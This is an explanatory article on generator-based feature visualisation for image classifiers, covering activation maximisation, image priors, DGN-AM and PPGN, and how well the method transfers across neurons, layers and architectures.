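# Does generator-based feature visualisation transfer across neurons, layers and network architectures?

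## Preferred inputs, learned image priors and the meaning of transfer

Feature visualisation is used to find out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A computer synthesises an image that makes that part respond strongly, and a person examines the image. Researchers have used the method mostly on image classifiers, programs that score a photograph against a fixed list of categories, such as "candle" or "school bus". Since 2016, some researchers have restricted the search to images that a second network, the generator, can produce. The results look far more like photographs. The question of transfer is whether the same generator still works when the network under study changes.

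An image classifier consists of layers of neurons, which many papers call units. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a simple rule to that sum (often replacing negative values with zero), and passes on a single number, its activation. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels. The last layer has one output neuron for each category, and the neurons in earlier layers are called hidden neurons. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the output neuron for the correct category tends to have the highest activation. Nobody specifies what the hidden neurons should detect, and there are so many weights that working it out by inspecting them is impractical. AlexNet, a widely studied classifier, has 60 million, according to *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and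 colleagues, 2015).

Neuroscientists earlier faced the same problem of finding out what a neuron responds to. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for a bar of light at a certain angle. Researchers can study a neuron in a network the same way, by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the neuron most. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) describes several problems with this method. It needs a collection similar to the training images, which may be unknown, and even a good collection lacks many images that would activate the neuron. Photographs are also ambiguous, because if a neuron has a high activation for a lawn mower on grass, we can't tell from the photograph whether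 the grass matters.

### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation searches for an image instead of selecting from the collection. If a(x) is the activation that an image x produces in the chosen neuron, the task is to find the x that makes a(x) as high as possible. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) credit Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the problem under this name in a 2009 report.

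The search usually starts from random noise. The computer runs the image through the network and reads the activation. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. The full set of these numbers is the gradient. Every value then moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

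x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. The cycle repeats until the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps is reached. The calculation is almost the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For an input of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, the search can adjust 154,587 values. It only climbs to a local peak, and a different start or step size can lead to a different image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still states the procedure in this form and notes that it works for any network whose gradients one can compute.

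### Why a free search produces noise

Without further constraints, the resulting image rarely looks like anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images using gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images at random and keep those that score higher. In fewer than 50 generations, evolution produced images that a network trained on handwritten digits classed as digits with 99.99% confidence, but that no person would read as digits. AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, was harder to fool by mutating individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, only 45 categories had an image above 99% confidence. With an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, median confidence rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, about what natural photographs receive. The researchers had hoped to produce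 recognisable images rather than these "fooling" images.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries between categories but not how probable an image is. In a space with so many dimensions, the region on the "starfish" side of the boundaries can be vastly larger than the small part of it that contains photographs of starfish. Nothing steers a search that maximises only the score towards that small part.

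Why the images fill with high-frequency patterns in particular is less certain. Yosinski and colleagues report that first-layer filters for coarse edges had average activations about 17 times those of filters for fine edges. They tentatively suggest that later layers may compensate with larger weights on the fine filters, which would make the gradient favour fine detail as it passes back through those weights. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point instead to operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave high-frequency patterns in the gradient, but they acknowledge that nobody fully understands the effect.

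Early work on fooling images also found differences between networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using one ImageNet network and tested them on a second with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The two networks agreed on the top label for 64% of the images. Between AlexNet and the deeper GoogLeNet, agreement fell to 20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other. These tests measured the transfer of finished images, not of a method for making them, but they suggest that much of what an unconstrained search exploits is specific to the particular network.

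### What hand-designed priors repaired

The usual remedy is to make the search favour natural-looking images as well as high activation. This can be done by maximising a(x) − R(x), where the penalty R(x) is large for unnatural images, or by adjusting the image slightly after every step to make it more natural. This preference is called an image prior. Before 2016 researchers designed these priors by hand, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) compared most of them on a single network.

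| Prior | What it does | What it repaired | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Shrinks all pixel values a little | Extreme pixel values | Unrealistic colours overall |
| Gaussian blur | Smooths the image during the search | High-frequency noise | Soft, blurry edges |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Noise, with edges still sharp | Odd colours, repeated fragments |
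| Jitter | Works on randomly placed crops of a larger canvas | Lack of crispness | Odd colours, repeated fragments |
| Centre bias | Changes the middle of the image more than the rim | Most of the duplicated objects | Objects with no setting around them |
| Average-image start | Begins from the mean of 15 similar photographs | Colours and general layout | Some repetition |

The standard illustration is the "bell pepper" output neuron of CaffeNet. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues run the search on this neuron with no prior. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees noise. With blur or total variation as the prior, several pieces of pepper appear scattered around the frame, but no single pepper. One explanation is that the network has learned only local cues such as shiny green skin. The survey raises another possibility, that a search that changes pixels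 one by one can always increase activation by adding another patch of skin, but has great difficulty coordinating a whole object. Both explanations predict scattered pieces, so we can't tell from this result which is right.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers into ten clusters and started one search from the average image of each. This produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups, where earlier methods had mixed them. But a search that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper drifted to a whole one. It may be that the neuron does not respond to stuffing, or that whole peppers are so common in the training data that the search moves towards them from almost any starting point. Nguyen and colleagues list both explanations without choosing between them, and the same uncertainty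 arises with every stronger prior.

Hand-designed priors are still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation often produces high-frequency artefacts, and it applies random rotation, scaling and cropping to counter them. *SALVE* (2025) combines similar transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values. A newer constraint, MACO, holds the amount of each spatial frequency in the image at the average for a set of real images and lets the search change only how those frequencies are arranged. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) credits MACO with more realistic results and with scaling to the largest vision models.

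### A prior that a network learns

All these rules describe natural images crudely. Yosinski and colleagues had already suggested in 2015 that earlier visualisations failed because their priors were too weak, and that a learned model of images might do much better. A learned image prior uses a network trained on real photographs to define what counts as natural. In the version most relevant here, that network is a generator, which turns a list of numbers, the code, into an image. The search changes the code instead of individual pixels. In deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, the code has 4,096 numbers. A small change to one of them alters many pixels together, so the search can move or reshape a whole object. The search can only reach images that the generator can produce, which excludes most noise of the kind that fools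 networks.

Olah and colleagues write that a strong learned prior gives the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the network under study and which from the prior. They arrange all the methods on a scale from no constraint, which yields fooling images, to a search through real photographs, which brings back the ambiguity of the lawn mower on grass. Strong learned priors are near the photograph end. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made constraints, which are weaker priors, may also add biases of their own.

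### Why transfer matters, and what can change

DGN-AM's default generator learned to reconstruct photographs from the internal features of one particular classifier, CaffeNet. It is possible to train a new generator for every network studied, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation. They also give a second, arguably more important, reason for wanting a general prior. If a single generator worked equally well for all networks, a difference between the images for two networks would be evidence of a difference between the networks. If it works better for one of them, the other's worse images may reflect only a worse fit with the generator.

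Four designs of classifier come up repeatedly in this work.

- **CaffeNet** is a minor variant of AlexNet with eight layers. The first five slide small filters across the image (a convolutional design) and the last three connect every neuron to every neuron of the layer before. The right label was among its five best guesses for about 80% of ImageNet test images.
- **GoogLeNet** is a 22-layer convolutional network that applies filters of several sizes side by side. It reaches 89% on the same measure.
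- **ResNet** is a family of very deep convolutional networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in. The 50-layer version reaches 93%.
- **Vision transformers** cut the image into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others, in place of sliding filters.

"Transfer" can mean several changes to the original set-up. In transfer to other neurons and layers, the generator and the target network (the network whose neurons one visualises) stay the same, and the search for a preferred input moves from an output neuron to a hidden one. This can fail because many hidden neurons respond to small features like corners and textures, while the generator learned from full photographs. In transfer to other training data, the target keeps its architecture but has learned from different images than the generator, for instance from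 scenes when the generator learned mostly from single objects. In transfer to other architectures, the training images stay the same and the target's design changes, for instance from CaffeNet to ResNet.

Transfer to other generators instead keeps the neuron fixed and changes the generator that produces its preferred image. If two generators produce similar images for a neuron, there is some reason to trust both, but any difference between the images must come at least partly from the generators. When an experiment changes two things at once, such as data and architecture, we can't tell which one made the images worse.

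In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues claimed that DGN-AM generalises "well to new datasets and somewhat well to different network architectures". Evaluating such a claim requires a definition of "well", and there are at least three candidates.

Visual quality is how natural and recognisable the image looks to people. It is the easiest aspect to see but the hardest to measure, and the 2016 paper accepts that people must judge it subjectively.

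The search optimises an image to increase a neuron's activation. Because neurons differ in their usual range of activation, a more useful measure is relative activation, which is the synthetic image's activation divided by the highest activation produced by any photograph in a reference set. A synthetic image with a relative activation above 1 is a super stimulus, meaning that it activates the neuron more than any photograph in the set does.

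Faithfulness is how far the image shows what the neuron responds to rather than what the generator tends to produce. This is the standard that matters for understanding the network, and meeting either of the other two does not guarantee it. An image can activate a neuron strongly without showing what distinguishes that neuron from others. For example, the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues notes that the preferred image for the "hartebeest" output neuron is likely to activate the "impala" neuron strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike.

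Fooling images already show that high activation doesn't require visual quality. In the gradient-ascent experiments of 2014, adding a prior made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence. The most direct evidence comes from DGN-AM, where Nguyen and colleagues remark that they found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. This is a single sentence in their method description, with no supporting figures, so it is weak evidence on its own. But they also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images and judged transfer to GoogLeNet and ResNet by eye, so their conclusion that it worked "somewhat well" is about visual quality.

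## How the generator-based method works

DGN-AM feeds the generator's output image into the target network and searches for an input code whose image strongly activates the chosen neuron. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so whatever the generator adds to the image comes from its earlier training.

### Training a generator to invert CaffeNet

For DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues downloaded generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) had already trained. Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, introduced DeePSiM ("deep perceptual similarity metrics"), a training objective for generating sharp images from compressed codes. They mainly used it to reconstruct photographs from CaffeNet's features, which shows what information each layer preserves. The DeePSiM generators are the networks they trained for this.

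During training, CaffeNet processes a photograph, x, up to fc6, its sixth layer and the first of three fully connected ones, which outputs 4,096 numbers. This truncated CaffeNet is the encoder, E, and the numbers are the code, E(x). The generator, G, is trained to reproduce the photograph from this code. It passes the code through three fully connected layers, rearranges the result into 256 grids of 4 by 4, and applies nine convolutional layers. Six of these double the width and height, so the output is a 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour channels, which DGN-AM crops to the 227 by 227 pixels that CaffeNet accepts.

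The difficult part is deciding what counts as a good reproduction. If training only minimises the squared difference between pixels, the results are blurry. The code doesn't record exactly where every hair or leaf was, and averaging over the likely positions gives the lowest expected squared error. In an earlier version of the paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of zebra stripes. A plain grey image has half the pixel error of the correct stripes shifted sideways by one stripe, even though the shifted stripes look more like the original.

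They therefore add up three losses, each multiplied by a weight:

L = λ_img · ‖G(E(x)) − x‖² + λ_feat · ‖C(G(E(x))) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv · log D(G(E(x)))

The first term is the image loss, the pixel difference between the two images. The second is the feature loss, which compares the images after passing both through a comparator network, C. In the DGN-AM generators, C is CaffeNet up to pool5, the pooled output of its fifth convolutional layer. Features at that depth change little when a detail moves slightly, but they still capture edges and textures. The third is the adversarial loss, which uses a discriminator network, D, to estimate how likely an image is to be a real photograph. D is trained alongside the generator on real photographs and the generator's current output. The generator's loss falls when D rates its images as real.

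The weights are 2 · 10⁻⁶ for the image loss, 0.01 for the feature loss and 100 for the adversarial loss. The image and feature losses are sums over many positions in the image and are much larger before weighting, so the adversarial loss's larger weight doesn't mean that it dominates.

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed each loss term in turn to see its effect. Without the adversarial loss, the reconstructions are very noisy, because many unnatural images have the same features as any given photograph. Without the feature loss, they are sharp but show the wrong things, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matches a blurry guess will satisfy the other two terms. Removing the image loss changes the pictures very little and mostly makes training harder to tune.

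They also measured the errors on a scale where 100% is the average distance between two unrelated test images. A generator trained on pixel differences alone reconstructs images from fc6 with an error of 46% in pixels and 79% in features. With all three losses, the pixel error rises to 55% but the feature error falls to 48%, which means that CaffeNet represents the reconstructions more like the original images.

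The comparator doesn't have to be trained on labelled images. The researchers tried two others in place of CaffeNet, a network trained on unlabelled video clips and an AlexNet with random weights, and both preserved the main features of the photographs. Both have essentially CaffeNet's architecture, though, so the test doesn't show whether a different design would work. In the earlier version of the method, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained small image-compression networks with different comparators, and their results suggest that a generator can get features wrong when its comparator is insensitive to them. Networks trained with AlexNet tended to corrupt fine details such as petals and sails, perhaps because AlexNet's first layer moves across the image four pixels at a time. A comparator that had learned to ignore colour changes led to images whose colours were slightly off.

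Training involves four networks but updates only G and D. After training, the comparator and the discriminator are no longer used, and plain DGN-AM uses the encoder only to measure the normal range of the codes.

The generator is limited to one image per code, so any variety has to come from finding different codes. The training data contain only one photograph for each code, so training does not reward the generator for producing varied images from the same code. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that feeding in random noise along with the code does not help.

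### Searching for a code

The search keeps the activation a(x) from before, but the image is now the generator's output, and the unknown is the code y:

maximise a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

The second term penalises codes with a large norm, ‖y‖, the length of the code as a vector. One step of the search goes as follows.

1. The generator turns the current code into an image.
2. The target network processes the image, and the computer reads off the chosen neuron's activation.
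3. Working backwards through the target network, the computer calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. It continues backwards through the generator, which converts those pixel-by-pixel values into 4,096 numbers, one for each element of the code.
5. Every element moves a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and any element that has left its permitted range goes back to the edge of it.

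In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are the chain rule:

∂a/∂y = J(y)ᵀ · ∂a/∂x

Here ∂a/∂x is the same gradient that fills an image with noise when the search changes pixels directly. J(y) is a table of how each colour value in the image changes when each element of the code rises slightly. Multiplying the two gives, for each code element, how much the neuron's activation changes when that element rises slightly. If no element can produce a particular change in the image, the part of ∂a/∂x that corresponds to that change drops out of the product. This is how the generator filters out high-frequency noise, but it would also filter out a feature the neuron really responds to if the generator could not produce it.

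The search needs the penalty and the permitted range because the generator was trained only on codes that came from photographs. Nguyen and colleagues describe the DeePSiM networks as close to generative models but not true ones, since their training never imposed any distribution on the codes. There is therefore no built-in way to draw a random plausible code, and the search could easily reach a code that no photograph would produce, for which the generator's output is unpredictable.

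The researchers ran validation photographs through the encoder, recorded the values of each code element, and confined each element to the interval [0, 3σ], where σ is that element's standard deviation. The lower limit is zero because fc6 replaces negative values with zero. They call this clipping a "primitive prior" on the code and report that it improved the images substantially. It is primitive because it limits each element separately, so a code can have all 4,096 values within range and still be a combination that no photograph produces.

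Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that the generator had memorised its training photographs, which its large capacity might have allowed. For each synthetic image, they looked for the closest training photograph of the same category, measuring distance in pixels and in the features of each of CaffeNet's eight layers.

### Why the code comes from fc6

A DeePSiM generator can invert any layer, and each layer gives a different code to search. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for conv3 and conv5 (the third and fifth convolutional layers) and for the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. They used CaffeNet as both encoder and target, and ran each generator with the settings that gave its best-looking images. Searching the convolutional codes typically produced highly repeated fragments, while searching the fully connected codes produced much more coherent pictures. The fc6 generator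 became the default because its images were the best.

Earlier layers are easier to invert because they keep more detail. In the measurements by Dosovitskiy and Brox, the pixel error is 43% when reconstructing from conv5, 55% from fc6, 61% from fc7 and 63% from the output layer. Reconstruction quality alone would therefore have favoured an earlier layer. But activation maximisation has to make up the entire code, whereas reconstruction starts from a code that a real photograph produced, with elements that already fit together.

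Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that each number in a convolutional code describes a small patch of the image, so the search has to tune many patches separately, and nothing fixes how many robins, for example, the whole picture should contain. A number in fc6 depends on the whole image and can carry information about the number, position and size of objects. The second is that convolutional codes have many more dimensions, which makes it harder to find a code that produces a realistic image.

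The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the convolutional codes are both more local and longer than the fully connected ones. Separating them would require a code that is local but short, or global but long. Neither explains why fc6 beat fc7, since both layers draw on the whole image. The reason may be that fc7 preserves less of the photograph, but that is a guess. CaffeNet was the only target network in the comparison, so fc6 may not be the best choice for visualising other networks.

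### PPGN and a learned prior on the code

DGN-AM images for a given neuron tend to look alike. For the "cardoon" output neuron, the method produces close-ups of one plant against a green background, with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles, much like the nine training photographs that activate the neuron most. Random photographs of cardoons vary far more. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to the crude prior on the code and replaces it with a learned one. The paper also gives a probabilistic account of activation maximisation that covers both the new method, PPGN, and the older variants.

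The account starts from the joint probability of an image x and a category y (y is no longer the code here):

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is high for images that look natural, whatever they show. The factor p(y|x) is the classifier's confidence that the image belongs to the category. Fooling images have a high p(y|x) and a very low p(x). If the category is fixed, a good visualisation is an image for which the product is large, and one can look for such images by repeating this update:

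x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a more typical photograph of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it towards one that the classifier assigns to the category with more confidence. The ε₃ term adds random noise, which moves the search from one solution to others. With suitable step sizes, the rule approximates the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard procedure for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. It is only an approximation because PPGN omits the step in which the full algorithm rejects some moves, and because the researchers tune the three multipliers separately.

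Earlier methods then differ only in their settings for (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). A free search is (0, 1, 0), with no prior and no noise. Shrinking the pixel values a little at every step is (λ, 1, 0), which amounts to assuming that natural images cluster around a mean image in a bell curve. DGN-AM is (λ, 1, 0) as well, except that the search moves through the code, now written h, instead of the pixels:

h ← (1 − λ)h + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|G(h))/∂h

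The rule closely matches the 2016 method, with three differences. The rule omits clipping. It shrinks h in proportion to its size, which corresponds to a penalty on the squared norm, whereas the published objective uses the plain norm. And DGN-AM increased the neuron's raw activation, while PPGN increases the logarithm of its probability, which falls when other neurons in the layer are more active. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues prefer the log probability because it favours images that activate the chosen neuron and not the others in its layer, which partly addresses the hartebeest and impala problem.

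To use the rule, one needs the gradient of log p(h), and nobody has a formula for the probability of a code. PPGN estimates it with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise that someone has added to its input. If R(h) is the cleaned-up version of h, the difference R(h) − h points roughly towards more probable codes. The update becomes:

h ← h + ε₁ · (R(h) − h) + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|G(h))/∂h + noise of size ε₃

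Nguyen and colleagues tried several sources for R, and the first attempts failed.

| Variant | What the search changes | Where the prior comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | An autoencoder for images | Images blur over time and hardly change in hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM | fc6 code | A hand-set rule | Good images, but the search stays with the same one |
| PPGN-h | fc6 code | A separate seven-layer autoencoder for codes | Much like DGN-AM in quality and variety |
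| Joint PPGN-h | fc6 code | Generator followed by encoder, trained with added noise | Faster movement between images and better quality |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | fc6 code | Generator followed by encoder, trained without noise | Best quality, slightly slower movement |

The two joint variants combine the generator, which turns a code into an image, with the encoder, which turns an image into a code. Running the generator and then the encoder gives a code-to-code network, R(h) = E(G(h)). Even if h is an implausible code, the generator tends to produce a natural-looking image, and encoding that image gives a more plausible code. The last variant trains its generator with the same three kinds of loss as a DeePSiM generator. This variant isn't formally a denoising autoencoder, because it is trained without added noise, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator tolerated noise of up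 to about 20% of the mean fc6 activation.

The settings were (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷), so the prior makes up a very small part of each step and the noise is almost zero. The prior still has a clear effect. In one test, the search for "planetarium" started from the code of a real photograph and was repeated with different values of ε₁. At zero the search stayed with one image, as in DGN-AM. With small values it moved from one planetarium to another, and with large values it drifted through generic pictures unrelated to the category. This is good evidence that the learned prior produced the variety, because only ε₁ changed.

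It is harder to say how much variety PPGN added, because the improvement over DGN-AM was judged by looking at their images side by side. For "volcano", samples from ten runs of the search include dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, among forests and glaciers, by day and by night, but people picked out and described these examples. The paper's measurements compare PPGN with real photographs and with another image generator, but not with DGN-AM. PPGN images are less varied than photographs, scoring 0.23 against 0.10 on an index of how similar images within a category are to each other, where lower means more varied. They are also less recognisable. A separate classifier assigns 59.6% of them to the intended category, against 76.1% of photographs.

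Several kinds of image can strongly activate a single neuron, and PPGN is more likely to find more than one of them, which is useful for studying the neuron. For this reason, the researchers applied it to hidden neurons as well as output neurons.

### What depends on the encoder and what on the target

Most of this machinery stays the same when the target changes. The code describes an image in terms of CaffeNet's fc6 features. If two photographs have identical fc6 values, the generator draws the same image for both, so the search cannot distinguish them even if the target responds to them very differently. The clipping range also comes from the encoder, since it reflects how strongly CaffeNet's own neurons respond to photographs. During training, the feature loss determined which errors the generator learned to avoid, and it measured those errors in CaffeNet's features. PPGN's best variant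 also runs the encoder at every step of the search to calculate R(h), so the pull towards plausible codes depends on CaffeNet as well.

The target contributes only the activation and its gradient with respect to the image, but it also affects the choice of settings. The penalty λ weighs the norm of the code against an activation, and activations have no common scale. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same λ has a tenth of the influence in the first network. Nguyen and colleagues mention in their survey that different architectures often need different settings for the best results, and they warn that the image prior may favour one target network or dataset over others.

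The method has a further advantage when the target is CaffeNet, because the target's first six layers are then the encoder itself. If the generator were a perfect inverse, the image G(h) would produce exactly the values h in the target's sixth layer. The search would in effect be setting those values directly, with only two more layers between them and the output neuron. The generator is far from perfect, with a feature error of 48%, but Dosovitskiy and Brox found that an image changed significantly only after four to eight rounds of encoding and reconstruction, so the correspondence is fairly stable. A target network with different features lacks this shortcut. The design therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work best on CaffeNet, although this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

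### A three-pixel example

A toy case shows how a good-looking image with a high activation can still mislead. Suppose an image has three pixels and always has length 1, meaning that the squares of its three values add up to 1. The generator can paint only pixels 1 and 2. Its code is a single angle θ, and it draws

G(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, 0)

A neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Among all images of length 1, a neuron with weights (3, 4, 0) responds most to (0.6, 0.8, 0), with an activation of 3 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.8 = 5. The generator can produce this image and the search finds it, so the visualisation is correct.

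Consider a neuron with weights (3, 0, 4). The unit-length image that activates it most is (0.6, 0, 0.8), again with an activation of 5, but the generator always sets pixel 3 to zero. The image gradient is (3, 0, 4), and the image changes with θ at the rate (−sin θ, cos θ, 0). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is the dot product of the two, −3 sin θ. The weight of 4 has no effect because it is multiplied by zero. Starting from 60 degrees, where the activation is 1.5, the search lowers θ to zero and returns the image (1, 0, 0), with an activation of 3.

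That image has no noise, but it omits the pixel that matters most to the neuron. Comparing its activation with those of real images doesn't reveal the omission. Suppose the best image in the reference set is roughly (0.5, 0.83, 0.25), which gives an activation of 2.5. The relative activation is then 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, so the synthetic image is a super stimulus even though it is unfaithful. The reference image contains a little of pixel 3, while the super stimulus contains none.

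We can see the shortfall in this example because we know that the neuron can reach 5. For a real network, a free search could find a higher activation, but it would usually come from a fooling image, which the generator is meant to exclude. A gap between the two activations could mean that the generator has kept out noise or that it has missed something the neuron responds to. The shortfall also makes networks harder to compare. Both neurons so far have the same maximum, but someone who saw only the generator's results, 5 and 3, might conclude that the second was harder to activate.

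Finally, a neuron with weights (0, 0, 5) responds only to pixel 3, so its activation is zero for every image the generator can produce. A search without the generator would move straight towards (0, 0, 1), but with the generator the gradient is zero at every angle, so the search never leaves its starting image.

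## Output neurons and hidden neurons of the original network

If DGN-AM works better on some networks than on others, it should work best on CaffeNet, because its generator learned to invert CaffeNet's features. Even on CaffeNet, it does not work equally well for every neuron.

### Whole objects and patches of texture

The best-known DGN-AM images come from CaffeNet's output neurons. They include a table lamp with its shade and base, a lipstick, a joystick, a lighthouse and a brambling (a small finch), all sharp and naturally coloured. For a fairer evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues also published images for 120 randomly chosen output neurons, and the quality of these varies more. Dogs often appear as patches of fur instead of whole four-legged animals. In another set of images, a school bus is off to one side of the frame.

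CaffeNet's low accuracy on some categories does not seem to explain the poor images. Nguyen and colleagues compared images from the 15 categories that CaffeNet recognises most accurately and the 15 it recognises least accurately, and the second group looked just as good to them. They suggest that accuracy is low for the second group because ImageNet contains near-duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which the network confuses. They made all these judgements by eye.

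### The canonical-image experiment

A patch of fur could mean that the method failed to draw the dog, or that the neuron responds more to fur than to whole dogs. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues picked five categories whose synthetic images did not show a canonical, or typical, view of the whole object. They moved the canonical photographs from each category into its own new category. They then added altered copies of photographs until each of the ten categories had about 1,300 images, like the others in ImageNet, and trained a network on all 1,005 categories.

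For the neurons of the new canonical categories, DGN-AM drew a complete school bus with wheels and windows, a standing Irish terrier and a standing tabby cat. For the neurons of the leftover categories, it drew fragments and odd views similar to those before. The researchers also reported how common canonical photographs were in the original categories, and compared those categories with ones that usually produce canonical images.

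| Category | Canonical photographs | What DGN-AM usually draws |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Fragments or odd views |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Fragments or odd views |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Fragments or odd views |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Fragments or odd views |
| Cup | 18% | Fragments or odd views |
| Joystick | 19% | Canonical view |
| Lipstick | 29% | Canonical view |
| Table lamp | 31% | Canonical view |
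| Beacon | 39% | Canonical view |
| Brambling | 49% | Canonical view |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method is probably accurate, and that some neurons yield no canonical view because they learned from varied photographs.

The experiment rules out the explanation that the generator cannot draw a whole bus or that the search cannot find one. It is weaker evidence about the original school bus neuron, because the split changed what the network had to learn. The new network had to distinguish canonical buses from other buses, which made the whole view useful, whereas the original neuron only had to distinguish buses from 999 other classes. The new training set was also unusually uniform. It came from about 26 photographs (two per cent of 1,300), so the network saw roughly 50 versions of each.

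The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Cup and joystick have nearly equal shares of canonical photographs, 18% and 19%, but fall into opposite groups, so that share can't fully explain the difference. The researchers also chose all ten categories already knowing what the synthetic images for each looked like.

The photographs that activate a neuron most are probably a better guide to its DGN-AM image than the average content of its category. Nguyen and colleagues noted that DGN-AM images resemble the nine most activating training photographs for "cardoon" and other categories. This supports the view that the composition comes from the neuron, but the resemblance was again judged by eye. A direct test would compare the original school bus neuron's activation for the 26 or so canonical photographs with its activation for the rest.

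### Neurons with several preferred image types

An accurate image can still show only part of what a neuron responds to. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues produced very different images for the same output neuron by starting the search from averages of different groups of photographs. Images for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Those for the "restaurant" neuron showed dining rooms and close-ups of plates. DGN-AM usually produces the same type of image for a neuron wherever the search starts.

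Nguyen and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to activate two neurons at once. If the search simply adds the two activations, the neuron that is easier to activate can take over, and a search for "bell pepper" and "candle" may end with just a pepper. They therefore penalised any difference between the two activations, a₁ and a₂:

maximise a₁(G(y)) + a₂(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ − γ‖a₁(G(y)) − a₂(G(y))‖

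where γ sets the strength of the new penalty. Combining "prison" with "candle" produced the outside of a prison at night, and "American lobster" with "candle" produced people eating lobster from a plate. These images show other things to which the prison and lobster neurons respond, but it is hard to say how much of each picture is due to the candle neuron.

### Similar neurons and selective objectives

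DGN-AM's usual objective includes the activation of only one neuron and does not penalise activating others, so an image generated for the "hartebeest" neuron can activate the "impala" neuron just as strongly or more strongly.

Nguyen and colleagues examined four pairs of similar categories, placing the synthetic images next to the four training photographs that activate each neuron most. In some pairs they could see the same differences in the synthetic images as in the photographs. The impala has longer horns and a yellower coat than the hartebeest, and the bullfrog has darker, rougher skin than the tree frog. Indian and African elephants were almost impossible to tell apart in either the photographs or the synthetic images. Judged by eye, the synthetic images within a pair resemble each other about as much as the photographs do, so the method is not obviously the cause of the resemblance.

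A selective objective rewards an image for activating the chosen neuron more than the others in its layer. The usual way to do this is with the softmax, which turns the activations of a layer into shares that add up to 1:

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Suppose the hartebeest and impala neurons both have an activation of 10 and all the others are far lower. Each then has a share of about 0.5. If a change to the image raises both activations to 12, the ordinary objective improves, but the shares stay at about 0.5. The hartebeest's share rises only if the image becomes more like a hartebeest than like an impala.

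The search can maximise either the share or its logarithm, and the gradients are

∂sᵢ/∂x = sᵢ · (∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x)

∂log sᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x

The gradients of the softmax share sᵢ and of its logarithm both subtract a weighted average of the gradients of all the neurons in the layer, which removes changes that would raise all their activations together. The gradient of the share is also multiplied by sᵢ. When 1,000 output neurons are equally active, sᵢ is 0.001, so a search that maximises the share makes very little progress at the start. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier researchers got poor images from the softmax and went back to raw activations. PPGN avoids the problem by using the logarithm.

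There is little published evidence about what selective images reveal. The DGN-AM researchers maximised the softmax for similar categories and obtained distinct patterns for the two elephant categories, but they couldn't fully interpret the patterns and did not publish the images. The survey also proposes maximising the "impala" activation while minimising "hartebeest", which would show how the network separates that pair.

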